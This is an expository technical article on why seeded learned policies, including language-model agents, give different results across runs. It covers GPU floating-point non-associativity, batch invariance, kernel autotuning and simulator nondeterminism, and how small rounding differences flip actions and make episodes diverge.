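# Reporting results from seeded but nondeterministic learned policies: mean and spread over seeds, or byte-identical reproduction

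## What a seed fixes in a learned policy, and what it leaves open

A learned policy is a trained model that maps observations to an action, or to probabilities over the available actions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. It covers both a network that steers a simulated car and a language model that clicks through a website for a user. Researchers evaluate these policies by running them many times and publishing a score, often with a random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. Using the same seed does not guarantee the same run, though readers may naturally assume it does.

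Two runs of a learned policy with the same seed often won't match. The seed fixes only the random choices, and a neural network's output on a graphics processor (GPU) can vary between runs for other reasons. Anyone reporting a result, including a result about safety, therefore has to decide whether to promise identical bytes on a second run or roughly the same average with a stated spread.

### The parts of a run

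A policy is usually written as a function $\pi$ that maps a history $h_t$ of what the agent has seen and done up to step $t$ to a probability distribution over actions. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this form to language-model agents, where the model's parameters serve as the policy and the actions are mainly text. *EnvRL* (2026) writes the same function as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $\theta$ denotes the trainable parameters and $a_t$ the action.

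The task environment is the simulator, game or set of tools in which the policy acts. An episode is one attempt at a task. Gymnasium's *Env*, the documentation of a programming interface for task environments, describes two flags for the end of an episode. "Terminated" means the agent reached a final state, good or bad, and "truncated" means something outside the task, typically a time limit, cut the episode short. The stack is the hardware, drivers, libraries and settings on which the policy and the task environment run.

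Random choices in a program come from a pseudorandom generator. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a *pseudorandom number generator* as a deterministic process that takes a seed and outputs a sequence that looks random under statistical tests. The same seed gives the same sequence every time, and NIST notes that different seeds give different sequences.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an example in which a language model assigns four candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) the probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Laid end to end, these fill the line from 0 to 1. The generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token whose segment contains it. A draw of 0.45 picks the third token, whose segment runs from 0.30 to 0.60. The seed fixes the draw, but the network's arithmetic determines the edges of the segments,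 and if it moves an edge past 0.45, the same draw picks a different token.

### Scripted policies and neural ones

Seeding can be enough to reproduce the results of a scripted policy, which follows hand-written rules. *ReForge* (2026) tested four rule-based programs that choose the quality of streaming video, running each on a CPU simulator and a GPU simulator with the same seed. All four recorded values matched in every one of the 200 episodes. This is partly because the simulators compute each random draw by hashing the seed with the draw's position (which environment, which episode, which piece of video), so a draw does not depend on how many others came before it.

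Matching scores is a weaker result than matching logs. The cyber-defence simulator in *NetForge RL* (2026) replays its observations and rewards bit for bit under a fixed seed. To make this possible, its log timestamps advance from a seeded starting time rather than the real time, because a log that records the actual time of day will differ on every run even if nothing else does.

Fixing the seed may not make a neural policy on a GPU repeatable. In *GzDRL* (2026), which trains policies in the robot simulator Gazebo, five training runs of a hovering task with one seed ended with the same return (total reward), 18.43, and every saved copy of the network had identical parameters. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, and none of their saved networks matched. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), which trains policies to earn reward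 while keeping a safety cost low, return differed by as much as 47% across five paired reruns on one task, and in four of the pairs the cost differed more than twofold at some point in training. Neural policies can therefore be repeatable, but a seed alone is poor grounds for expecting it.

### What seeds control

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the sources of nondeterminism common to most programs of this kind. One of them is the GPU. The rest are random choices that seeds can control:

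- The network starts from random weights.
- Training uses minibatches, small random samples of data. In deep Q-learning, the method that Nagarajan and colleagues studied on an Atari game, these come from a store of about a million past steps.
- The policy explores during training. The Atari agent acted entirely at random at first, and by the millionth frame it took a random action one time in ten.
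- Many policies draw their actions from the probabilities they compute, in testing as well as in training. Language models draw each token this way unless the user turns sampling off.
- The task environment has chance events of its own. The Atari simulator has a setting under which, a quarter of the time, it repeats the agent's previous action in place of the one the agent just chose.

A single seed rarely controls all of these sources of randomness. Nagarajan and colleagues used separate seeded generators for exploration, minibatch sampling and the random pauses at the start of an episode. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the guidance for a major deep-learning library, gives separate instructions for seeding PyTorch, Python, the numerical library NumPy and the worker processes that load data. Gymnasium keeps one generator for the task environment and another for sampling random actions.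 If no seed is supplied, it takes one from a source such as the system clock. Its documentation recommends passing a seed only once, right after creating the environment, because passing one again restarts the generator. A script that passes the same seed before every episode therefore replays the same chance events, so fifty episodes may all be repeats of the same one.

Setting the seed has no effect in some task environments. One of the simulators in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* could not recreate its starting states from the supplied seeds, so its episodes were random draws.

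What a seed controls also depends on how the policy was trained. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares four policies for a low-cost robot arm. The seed sets the initial weights and the other training randomness for the two policies trained from scratch, but only the sampling order and the noise for the two that start from a pretrained model. Results over several seeds for a pretrained policy therefore don't include the variation between pretraining runs, and this applies to most language-model agents.

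### What seeds leave open

A GPU can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and because it rounds as it goes, the total can differ slightly. A seed doesn't prevent this, because it only controls random number generators, and the order of addition doesn't depend on one.

The software may also choose its algorithm while it runs. cuDNN, the NVIDIA library that handles many neural-network operations, can time several algorithms for the same operation and keep the fastest. According to PyTorch's guidance, noise in those timings can change which algorithm it picks on the next run, even on the same machine. The guidance also describes operations that allocate memory without clearing it, so a program that reads the memory before filling it will compute with whatever was there.

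Timing matters at a larger scale when a training system runs several parts at once. *Cleanba* (2023) describes the problem in IMPALA, an architecture in which "actor" threads play the game while a "learner" updates the policy. If the learner finishes an update while an actor is partway through a stretch of play, the data from that stretch comes from two versions of the policy. How often this happens depends on how the computer schedules its threads, which can vary from run to run even when every seed is fixed.

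PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, across platforms, or between CPU and GPU, even with identical seeds. Simulators have similar limits. Isaac Lab is a robot-learning framework that simulates physics on the GPU. Its guidance, *Reproducibility and Determinism*, guarantees identical results for rigid and jointed bodies on the same hardware and software version, but not for cloth or soft bodies.

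Language-model agents also depend on the outside world. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a live webpage from changing or a request from timing out. A benchmark can remove that problem by building its own websites. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) does so for 1,800 web tasks. Each task has a seed that determines every user profile and message, and the sites always respond to the same action in the same way. The paper still could not guarantee exact repeats for the OpenAI and Anthropic agents, which run on the companies' own servers, but it observed low variance across runs. For agents with public weights, it turned sampling off and took this to ensure deterministic outputs. On Hydari and Iqbal's account, that is a little too strong, because the server may process a request alongside different requests each time, which can change the model's scores slightly and so change which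 of two nearly tied options it picks.

A shared seed also stops being useful partway through a run once two runs take a different action, because the same random numbers then apply to different situations. Nagarajan and colleagues note that a single deviation is enough to make seeded exploration diverge.

### Training seeds, evaluation seeds and same-seed reruns

"We ran five seeds" can describe quite different experiments. A training seed starts the random number generators used in training. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), for instance, it fixes the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random draws used to choose the agent's actions while it learns. Five training seeds therefore produce five different policies. An evaluation seed starts the generators used to test a finished policy, so five evaluation seeds may mean one policy tested under five sets of circumstances.

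*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* lists its training seeds, such as 42, 123 and 456, separately from its evaluation seeds, which run from 10000 to 10049. However, using different seeds does not ensure that the policy is tested on different scenarios. In the paper's driving simulator, the evaluation seeds map back into the pool of training scenarios, as the paper acknowledges, so the test does not measure how the policy copes with unfamiliar roads.

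A same-seed rerun keeps every seed and setting fixed, so any difference in the results must come from something the seeds don't control. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) ran this check on a search program that calls a language model on a provider's servers. Across eight runs with the same search seed and initial samples, the score still varied on 23 of the 120 tasks, which the paper attributes to the provider's responses. Running five training seeds or five evaluation seeds would not have isolated that effect.

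### Deterministic programs and fixed conditions

Nagarajan and colleagues call an implementation deterministic if it always produces identical outputs for a given input under fixed experimental conditions. They built one by seeding every random choice and switching PyTorch to deterministic GPU operations, then confirmed that separate runs agreed by comparing the network's weights at intervals during training.

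The condition at the end of that definition matters. When they ran the same implementation on two machines, each machine repeated its own results exactly, but their results differed. The learning curves overlapped at the start, where the initial weights were identical, and then separated. The machines had different GPU architectures, operating systems and library versions, so the comparison could not show which of these was responsible. The program was run-to-run deterministic, meaning that it produced the same bytes each time it got the same full input on the same stack, but this does not guarantee the same bytes on a different stack.

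Nobody can easily say which parts of the stack must stay fixed. To prove that the version of the Atari simulator is irrelevant, one would have to try every version while holding everything else constant, which Nagarajan and colleagues call intractable. The practical answer is to record everything. According to *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), what a second team needs includes the hardware, driver, GPU software, simulator, exact commands, saved model, seeds, initial states, and the code that processes actions and decides whether an attempt succeeded.

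### Three ways to check a result

The least demanding check is re-analysis, which recomputes the reported figures from the saved records of the original runs. *WritePolicyBench* (2026), a benchmark for what a system should write to limited memory, makes this easy because its pipeline logs each episode in one step and turns the logs into tables in a later step. Repeating only the later step will expose a wrong average or a dropped episode, but it can't show whether the policy would behave the same way again, because it doesn't run the policy.

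Byte-identical reproduction means rerunning everything and getting outputs that match the original byte for byte. For a robot policy, the strict form in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* covers the simulator state, camera images, action, reward and success label at every step.

Statistical reproduction checks whether the results of a fresh set of runs agree with the reported ones within a margin stated beforehand. Someone who picks the margin after seeing both results can make almost any two numbers agree. The robot-manipulation paper rests its claims on a statistical standard of this general kind and uses bitwise comparison as a diagnostic. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* likewise advises others to aim to reproduce its averages over seeds and their intervals rather than any single training run.

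These descriptive names are clumsy, but the usual words are worse because researchers define them in conflicting ways. Nagarajan and colleagues use "replicability" for repeating an experiment exactly and "reproducibility" for getting the same qualitative result with minor differences. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" when the data and code are the same, and "replicability" for new studies with new data. Barba (2018) catalogued how many fields use these words and found that some groups' definitions directly contradict each other.

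The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Under the old rules in *Artifact Review and Badging*, "Results Replicated" meant that another team had confirmed the findings with some help from the original authors' code or data, and "Results Reproduced" meant that it had done so without any. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two meanings to match usage outside computing. The archived page of old rules now contains both senses, with a revised definition of reproducibility near the top and the original badge further down. ACM did not change the badges it had already awarded, so "Results Replicated" on a paper badged in April 2020 means that the second team used the original authors' materials, but on one badged that June it means that the team built its own.

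## Why a GPU can return different numbers from the same computation

A calculator that keeps three significant digits and rounds after every step can give different totals for the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts at 100 and adds 0.4 six times, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, so the total stays at 100. If it adds the six small numbers first, it gets 2.4 without any rounding, and 100 plus 2.4 is 102.4, which rounds to 102.

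A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent that places the point, which lets one format hold both very large and very small values. When a program adds a small number to a large one, the sum has no room for the small number's last digits, and rounding discards them. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding $10^{20}$ to 0.1 and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but if the two large numbers cancel first, the answer is 0.1. He also used a script to add eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders. Their exact sum is zero, but the script produced more than a hundred different totals.

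The errors are usually tiny. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues summed a million random 64-bit numbers in their stored order and again after a shuffle, and the totals differed by two or three parts in $10^{15}$ (*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, 2024). But neural networks run in much coarser formats. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits, so the three-digit calculator is a realistic comparison. Programs often keep the running total in 32 bits to reduce the rounding error, but 32-bit sums are rounded too.

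Parallel hardware changes the order in which numbers are added, but this changes the result only if the additions round, and integer additions don't. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, points out that when a model multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products into a 32-bit integer, every order gives the same total, as long as the total fits.

### Additions in order of arrival

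A GPU adds up a long list by splitting it among many cores that work in parallel, then combining their partial sums. One way to combine them is atomic addition, in which each core adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware ensures that every partial sum is counted, but the order of the additions depends on the order in which the cores finish. If one core holds the 100 from the example and six others hold 0.4 each, the total is 100 when the 100 arrives first and 102 when it arrives last. The total can therefore differ between runs with the same seed, program and input.

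A kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) can avoid this by combining the partial sums in a fixed order, so that the result doesn't depend on which core finishes first. CUB, a library of basic GPU operations, does this by default. According to NVIDIA, it adds within each thread, then across small groups of threads, then across larger blocks, and a second kernel adds up the blocks. The fixed order has little effect on the speed of a plain sum. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed several versions, the best fixed-order one was 0.2% slower than the atomic one on NVIDIA's V100, about 4.5% slower on the newer GH200, and slightly faster on an AMD chip.

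Atomic additions remain mainly in operations where the destination of each number depends on the data. PyTorch's `index_add` and `scatter_add` take a list of values and a list of positions, and add each value at its position. Many values can share a position, and the kernel can't plan their order in advance without extra work. An older version of PyTorch's guidance lists these two and `bincount` as using atomic additions in their ordinary forward computation. The extra work can make an operation much slower. On an H100, Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured about 13 microseconds for `index_add` with atomic additions and 161 for the deterministic version.

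The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists several dozen operations that are normally nondeterministic, but many of them rarely produce different results. In a sweep of 10,000 runs on an H100, Shanmugavelu and colleagues saw only nine of the documented operations vary, including running sums, transposed convolutions and several kinds of indexed write. Results varied more often with large inputs than with small ones, so an operation can give identical results in a small test and still vary at full scale.

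### The concurrency explanation fails for a language model's forward pass

People often explain a language model's changing answers in just this way: the cores run concurrently, they finish in an unpredictable order, and rounding does the rest. Horace He's article argues that this is wrong for the forward pass, the computation that leads from a model's input to its output. (Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change.)

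His first test multiplies two random 2048-by-2048 matrices in bfloat16 on a GPU, repeats the multiplication 1,000 times and compares each result with the first. They all match exactly. The test uses floating-point numbers and plenty of concurrency, so if those two were enough to cause nondeterminism, some repeats should have differed.

The results agree because the multiplication doesn't need atomic additions. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to work alone. With 500 rows to sum, for example, each core can add up a whole row. When a kernel must divide one sum among several cores, it can split 100 numbers into five groups of 20, then add the five subtotals in a fixed order. Thinking Machines reports that the typical forward pass of a language model contains no atomic additions. *God Does Not Play Dice*, an October 2026 paper on GPU kernels written by language models, says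 only that they are uncommon there.

The second test multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows, as if 2,048 requests had come in together, by another matrix. It then multiplies the first row alone by that same matrix. Mathematically, the first row of the answer should be the same both ways, but the two versions differ by as much as 1,669.25.

That figure would be far smaller with ordinary inputs. Here the entries of both matrices run evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, so each number in the first row of the answer is a sum of 4,096 products that range from about a million down to about minus a million. Most of this cancels, leaving rounding errors that are large relative to the remaining sum. Each of the two computations repeats exactly, so anyone who runs the script again on the same GPU and software gets the same gap between them.

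A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and computes them together. A computation is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests share its batch. The matrix multiplication in He's example is run-to-run deterministic but not batch-invariant. A user who sends the same prompt twice may share a batch with three other requests the first time and forty the second. Run-to-run determinism guarantees the same result only when the full input is the same, and here the full input includes other users' requests, which the user can neither see nor control.

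He therefore blames varying server load for the nondeterminism of nearly all language-model services, and notes that services running on CPUs or Google's TPUs would have the same problem. When he switched to batch-invariant kernels, 1,000 repeats of one prompt gave identical text, which is good evidence that he had found the main cause in his own setup.

He concedes in a note that not every matrix routine is run-to-run deterministic. *CUBLAS Library*, NVIDIA's manual for its matrix library, guarantees bit-identical results from run to run on the same kind of GPU, except when a program runs several streams of work at once, because the library may then pick different internal implementations. Concurrency can therefore alter a forward pass by changing which kernel runs, even without atomic addition.

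The claim is also about language models, not neural networks in general. Graph neural networks, which pass messages between connected points, often use `index_add` in their forward pass. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained such a network deterministically and then ran it with nondeterministic `index_add`, about 12% of its output values changed.

### How the size of a batch changes a sum

A kernel that suits a large batch can leave much of the GPU idle on a small one. For a large matrix product, the kernel cuts the output into tiles and assigns each tile to one core, which computes every sum in it from start to finish. A 1,024 by 1,024 output cut into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, too few to keep a modern GPU busy. The library may then switch to a "split-K" kernel (K is the dimension along which the sums run), in which two or more cores each add up part of the same sum.

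On the calculator, one core that starts with 100 and adds six 0.4s one at a time gets 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. If one core adds three of the 0.4s to the 100 while another adds up the remaining three, the subtotals are 100 and 1.2, and the total rounds to 101. Each method gives the same total every time it is repeated.

Batch size can also change which hardware instruction the GPU uses. Tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply small blocks of a matrix in one operation, have different instructions for different block sizes, and these may add numbers in different internal orders. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

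Attention, the operation in which a model uses earlier tokens to compute the next one, is harder to keep stable. During text generation, each request has one new token to process but may have thousands of earlier ones to sum over, so the kernel often has to split that sum. In one kernel that *God Does Not Play Dice* examines, the number of splits depends partly on the batch size, so the batch size affects which stretch of the earlier text each split covers.

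How the server processes a request can also change the result. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. If it handles 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks. If 80 of them are already in the cache and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, which changes how the sum is grouped. This can affect reproducibility checks that resend the same prompt, because a repeated prompt is the most likely to be in the cache.

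Higher precision makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026) ran NVIDIA's matrix routine in 32-bit arithmetic and compared the first row of each batch with the same row computed alone. On the A100 and H100, the row's bits changed at every batch size they tried above one.

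Most standard kernels that process tokens one by one give a request the same result in row 3 of a batch as in row 30, as long as the batch size stays the same. *CoRun* (2026) calls these kernels position-invariant. "Stream-K" kernels are one exception, because they split the sums differently in different parts of the output to balance the load.

### Training, where the order of arrival does matter

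The concurrency explanation holds for much of training. If the forward pass reads one value in several places, the backward pass produces a correction from each place, and the program has to add the corrections together. The repeated reads are harmless, but the program may use atomic additions to sum the corrections in one location. For example, PyTorch's list includes `index_select` and `repeat_interleave`, which pick out or repeat array entries, only for the backward pass.

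For language models, the main case is attention. In the forward pass, each core takes some of the queries (each token has one) and goes through the keys and values of the earlier tokens by itself, so no two cores write to the same place. In the backward pass of FlashAttention-2, a widely used fast implementation, each core instead takes a block of keys and can compute the corrections for those keys by itself. But a query uses many blocks of keys, so many cores each compute part of the correction for the same query, and by default they add their parts atomically. A common alternative that He mentions, written in the GPU language Triton, avoids this by computing some quantities twice, which takes 40% more arithmetic.

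PyTorch can run attention through any of four backends, and its 2026 documentation rates the determinism of each:

| Backend | Forward pass | Backward pass | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Deterministic | Deterministic | Uses standard operators; the rating assumes that PyTorch's deterministic setting is on |
| Flash attention | Deterministic | Nondeterministic | Uses atomic additions by default |
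| Efficient attention | Deterministic | Nondeterministic | May split the work across keys |
| cuDNN attention | Deterministic | Nondeterministic | cuDNN 9.18 added a deterministic option for one 16-bit format, but PyTorch does not use it yet |

Each rating applies to a single backend. PyTorch picks the backend at run time, and the documentation does not guarantee that two backends will match bit for bit on the same input, because they add in different orders. A "Deterministic" rating in the forward column also does not imply batch invariance.

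Convolutional networks, which many camera-based policies use, can also produce different results from the same computation. NVIDIA's *Odds and Ends*, part of the cuDNN manual, lists several backward routines for convolution and pooling whose results may vary even on one kind of GPU because they use atomic additions. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* warns that, by default, the gradients (the corrections to the weights) can differ slightly between runs even with a fixed seed.

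These small differences can make every trained model unique. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small graph network 1,000 times on identical inputs, with `index_add` as the only source of nondeterminism. After ten passes through the data, no two networks had the same weights, although all reached a similar loss.

In an older experiment, *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained an image classifier 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of test accuracy across runs was 0.020 with the same seed and 0.027 with different seeds. They conclude that GPU nondeterminism accounts for about 74% of the standard deviation. However, the share should be calculated from variances, because those add when the sources are independent and standard deviations do not. This puts the GPU's share at about 55%, which is still large. The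 figure comes from one model in TensorFlow 1, and the share can also be zero, as in the identical *GzDRL* training runs.

### Algorithms that the software picks by timing them

Even if a kernel always adds in the same order, results can change when the software uses a different kernel. The first time a program calls a convolution with a new set of sizes, cuDNN times several algorithms, and the program uses the fastest until it exits. A researcher may therefore get identical numbers when repeating a computation within one session, but different numbers after restarting the program. Switching off the timing does not always solve the problem, because the chosen algorithm may itself be nondeterministic.

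Other parts of the software run similar trials, known as autotuning. Inductor, PyTorch's compiler, times different configurations for matrix products, attention and sums. PyTorch's developers warn that the numerical results of sums are very sensitive to the configuration. Cooper and colleagues tested how stable these choices are by running the same search for nine matrix shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The search chose the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of the nine shapes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the choice changed for one shape, because noise in the timings changed the ranking of nearly equal candidates.

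Chen's work with 8-bit integers shows that the choice of kernel can change a model's output on a single GPU. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, can run the same integer layer through either of two kernels, CUTLASS or Triton, and picks one according to the hardware and built-in rules. Each kernel repeats its own output exactly, but on a model with 1.7 billion parameters the two kernels' outputs matched bit for bit in only 8 of 196 layers, and the kernels produced different text on all eight test prompts.

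Chen traces the difference to the step after the integer sum, where the kernel multiplies the total by two scaling factors and rounds the result to bfloat16. A kernel may multiply in either order, and the two orders can round differently. Fixing the order of addition would not have made these kernels agree, because integer sums give the same total in any order.

### More GPUs, other GPUs and newer libraries

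When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs often each compute part of every sum, so the number of GPUs affects the result in the same way as the number of splits. In the calculator example, two GPUs give 101, and four GPUs that hold two, two, two and one of the numbers give 102 if the program adds their subtotals in that order. Training on several GPUs adds another sum, because each GPU computes corrections from its own share of the data and the program then averages them.

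The order can also vary between runs on the same set of GPUs, and Shanmugavelu and colleagues name communication between chips as another source of variation. Some hardware prevents this. Thinking Machines notes that sums computed inside NVIDIA's network switches are deterministic on Blackwell GPUs and, with CUDA 12.8 or later, on the previous Hopper generation. But this makes a run repeatable only on the same number of GPUs. In the NVIDIA talk *Determinism in Deep Learning*, Riach (2019) limits the guarantee of deterministic results to setups with the same number of GPUs, GPU architecture, driver, CUDA, cuDNN and framework versions, and way of distributing the work.

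NVIDIA currently guarantees bitwise-identical results from its matrix library only within one toolkit version, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of core groups (streaming multiprocessors). It makes no bitwise guarantee for cuDNN across architectures. It also warns that changing the memory layout or number of threads can change the bits a matrix routine returns, even when the function and inputs are the same.

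Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix products through NVIDIA's library in 32-bit arithmetic on the A100, L40S and H100, and none of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs disagreed, between 88% and 99% of the output values differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. The results differ partly because the library picks different kernels for different GPUs, and partly because tensor cores round in ways that NVIDIA does not officially document and that change from one generation to the next. A nominally 32-bit multiplication may also run on tensor cores in TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to about ten binary digits, unless the user turns TF32 off.

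Some differences between machines come from the input rather than the arithmetic. The prompt template for the language model Llama 3.2 normally inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts. Because of this, Cooper and colleagues saw up to 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs in comparisons that otherwise showed no divergence. They fixed the date before running their reported experiments. Comparing the exact input tokens can rule out this cause before a difference is attributed to the GPU.

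### Physics simulators on the GPU

Robot policies often train and run in a simulator that computes the physics on a GPU. The simulator also computes sums, for instance when several contacts push on one body at once, so the observations can vary before they reach the policy's network. Even if the developers have tested the simulator for repeatable results, a user's setup may fall outside the cases they tried.

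A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *"Rewards" in repetitive tests are clearly different*, describes a possible example. A user of Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA robot simulator, repeatedly tested one saved policy for a six-axis robot. With the simulator's GPU pipeline, and with PyTorch's deterministic setting on, the total reward jumped between about 170 million and 925 million. With the CPU pipeline, it was 173,245,376 in every test after the first.

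The user first suspected the seed and later the size of the reward, but dropped both ideas. The reward had passed about 16.8 million, above which a 32-bit floating-point number cannot hold every whole number exactly. Rounding could change the last few digits of the total but could not multiply it by five. An NVIDIA employee thought it quite possible that the GPU pipeline was the cause, but nobody in the thread confirmed the cause. The software is also old (PyTorch 1.8), so the case is weak evidence of how often current simulators have this problem.

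A fairly easy test for nondeterminism in the simulator is to record the actions from one episode and feed them to the simulator twice from the same starting state, without running the policy. If the observations differ, the policy's network can't be the cause.

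## How a rounding difference becomes a different behaviour

The calculator in the previous section gave a total of 100 or 102 for the same seven numbers, depending on the order in which it added them. A policy's network computes the score of each available action as a total like this. A change in a score matters only if the policy takes a different action, and how easily that happens depends on whether it always takes the top-scoring action or draws one at random.

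### Near-ties between the top two scores

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest score. Suppose a driving policy scores braking at 100 in one run and 102 in the next, and scores steering at 101 both times. The policy steers in the first run and brakes in the second. If steering had scored 90, the policy would have braked both times.

A greedy choice therefore flips only when the gap between the top two scores is smaller than the numerical error in that gap. The rounding errors in the two scores can point in opposite directions, so if each score can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, only a gap wider than $2\varepsilon$ rules out a flip.

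In language models the raw scores go by the name of logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two tokens swapping order in a model running in bfloat16. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, with the same text up to that point, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

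A lead of almost six percentage points corresponds to a logit gap of only 0.125. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, one rounding step was enough to turn the lead into a tie.

### A fixed draw and a moving boundary

Rounding can change which action a sampling policy takes even when no two actions have similar probabilities. Suppose a policy has two actions and takes the first, which has a probability of about 0.6, whenever a random draw is below that probability. If the seed fixes the draw at 0.6000, the policy takes the first action when rounding makes the probability 0.6001 and the second when rounding makes it 0.5999. A greedy policy would take the first action in both cases, because the second has a probability of only about 0.4.

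Here, the draw has to be close to the boundary between two actions. A random draw lands between 0.5999 and 0.6001 with a probability of 0.0002, or once in 5,000 steps on average. More actions mean more boundaries, and each boundary that moves adds to the chance.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much these probabilities vary. They ran test questions 50 times alongside other requests, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs and one Huawei chip. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied at all.

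In a softmax over two tokens, a small change $d$ in the logit gap changes the first token's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)d$. If $d$ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.1 percentage points. A rounding difference is therefore unlikely to change the next token under either method when the model is nearly certain of it.

Fixing the seed does not protect a sampling policy from rounding differences. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested Janus-Pro, an image generator that picks pieces of an image one at a time, as a language model picks words. They compared images generated alone with images generated in a batch, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Similarity fell to 0.261 with seeded sampling and to 0.229 with greedy choice. Replaying the same batch gave bit-identical images, so the change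 in batching caused the difference.

### How often the scores are close enough

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, counted how often batching changed a model's top choice. They gave a small Qwen model fixed passages of text and recorded its top choice at 32,640 positions. They ran each passage alone, then alone again as a control, then in a batch of 32. The top choice changed at 62 positions (0.19%) in the batched run and at none in the control.

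All 62 flips came from the 1,405 steps (4.3% of the total) where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. The model is small by current standards, at half a billion parameters, but the paper cites earlier work that reported flip rates of 0.3% to 1.3% in larger models.

The number of flips depends strongly on the number format. On a single type of GPU, with the same number of steps, bfloat16 gave 320 flips, the finer 16-bit format FP16 gave 45, and 32-bit arithmetic gave none. The smallest change in the gap was exactly eight times larger in bfloat16 than in FP16, as expected, because bfloat16 has three fewer binary digits of precision.

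Other settings have less predictable effects. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no numerical change with 512-token passages at any batch size they tried, but more than half of the gaps changed with 384-token passages in batches of eight. Someone who tested only the longer passages would have concluded that the model was stable.

There is also no simple rule for how batch size affects variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. The three papers measured somewhat different quantities on different software, so each result may hold for its own setup, but a flip rate measured on one setup is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

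### From a single flip to a different episode

Even a very small flip rate adds up over a long episode. If each step has a chance $p$ of flipping, the chance that an episode of $n$ steps contains at least one flip is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the policy's action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping at each step, about 9.5% of 1,000-step episodes diverge, and 63% of 10,000-step episodes do. Half of all episodes diverge by about step 6,900.

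| Flip chance per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

For a language-model agent, each token is a step, because a rounding difference can change which token the agent picks. An agent that makes thirty tool calls and reasons for a few hundred tokens before each one takes about 10,000 steps.

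Measurements by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty closely match the formula. They had a fine-tuned Qwen model answer 256 school maths questions, each alone and in a batch of 32. The answers averaged 119 tokens, and the model's top choice differed at 197 of roughly 30,000 steps, or about 0.65%. At that rate, the formula predicts that 54% of the answers would diverge, and 53.8% did.

It assumes that every step carries the same risk, which is clearly false for any particular prompt. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with sampling off and 1,000 tokens per answer. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". In total there were 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

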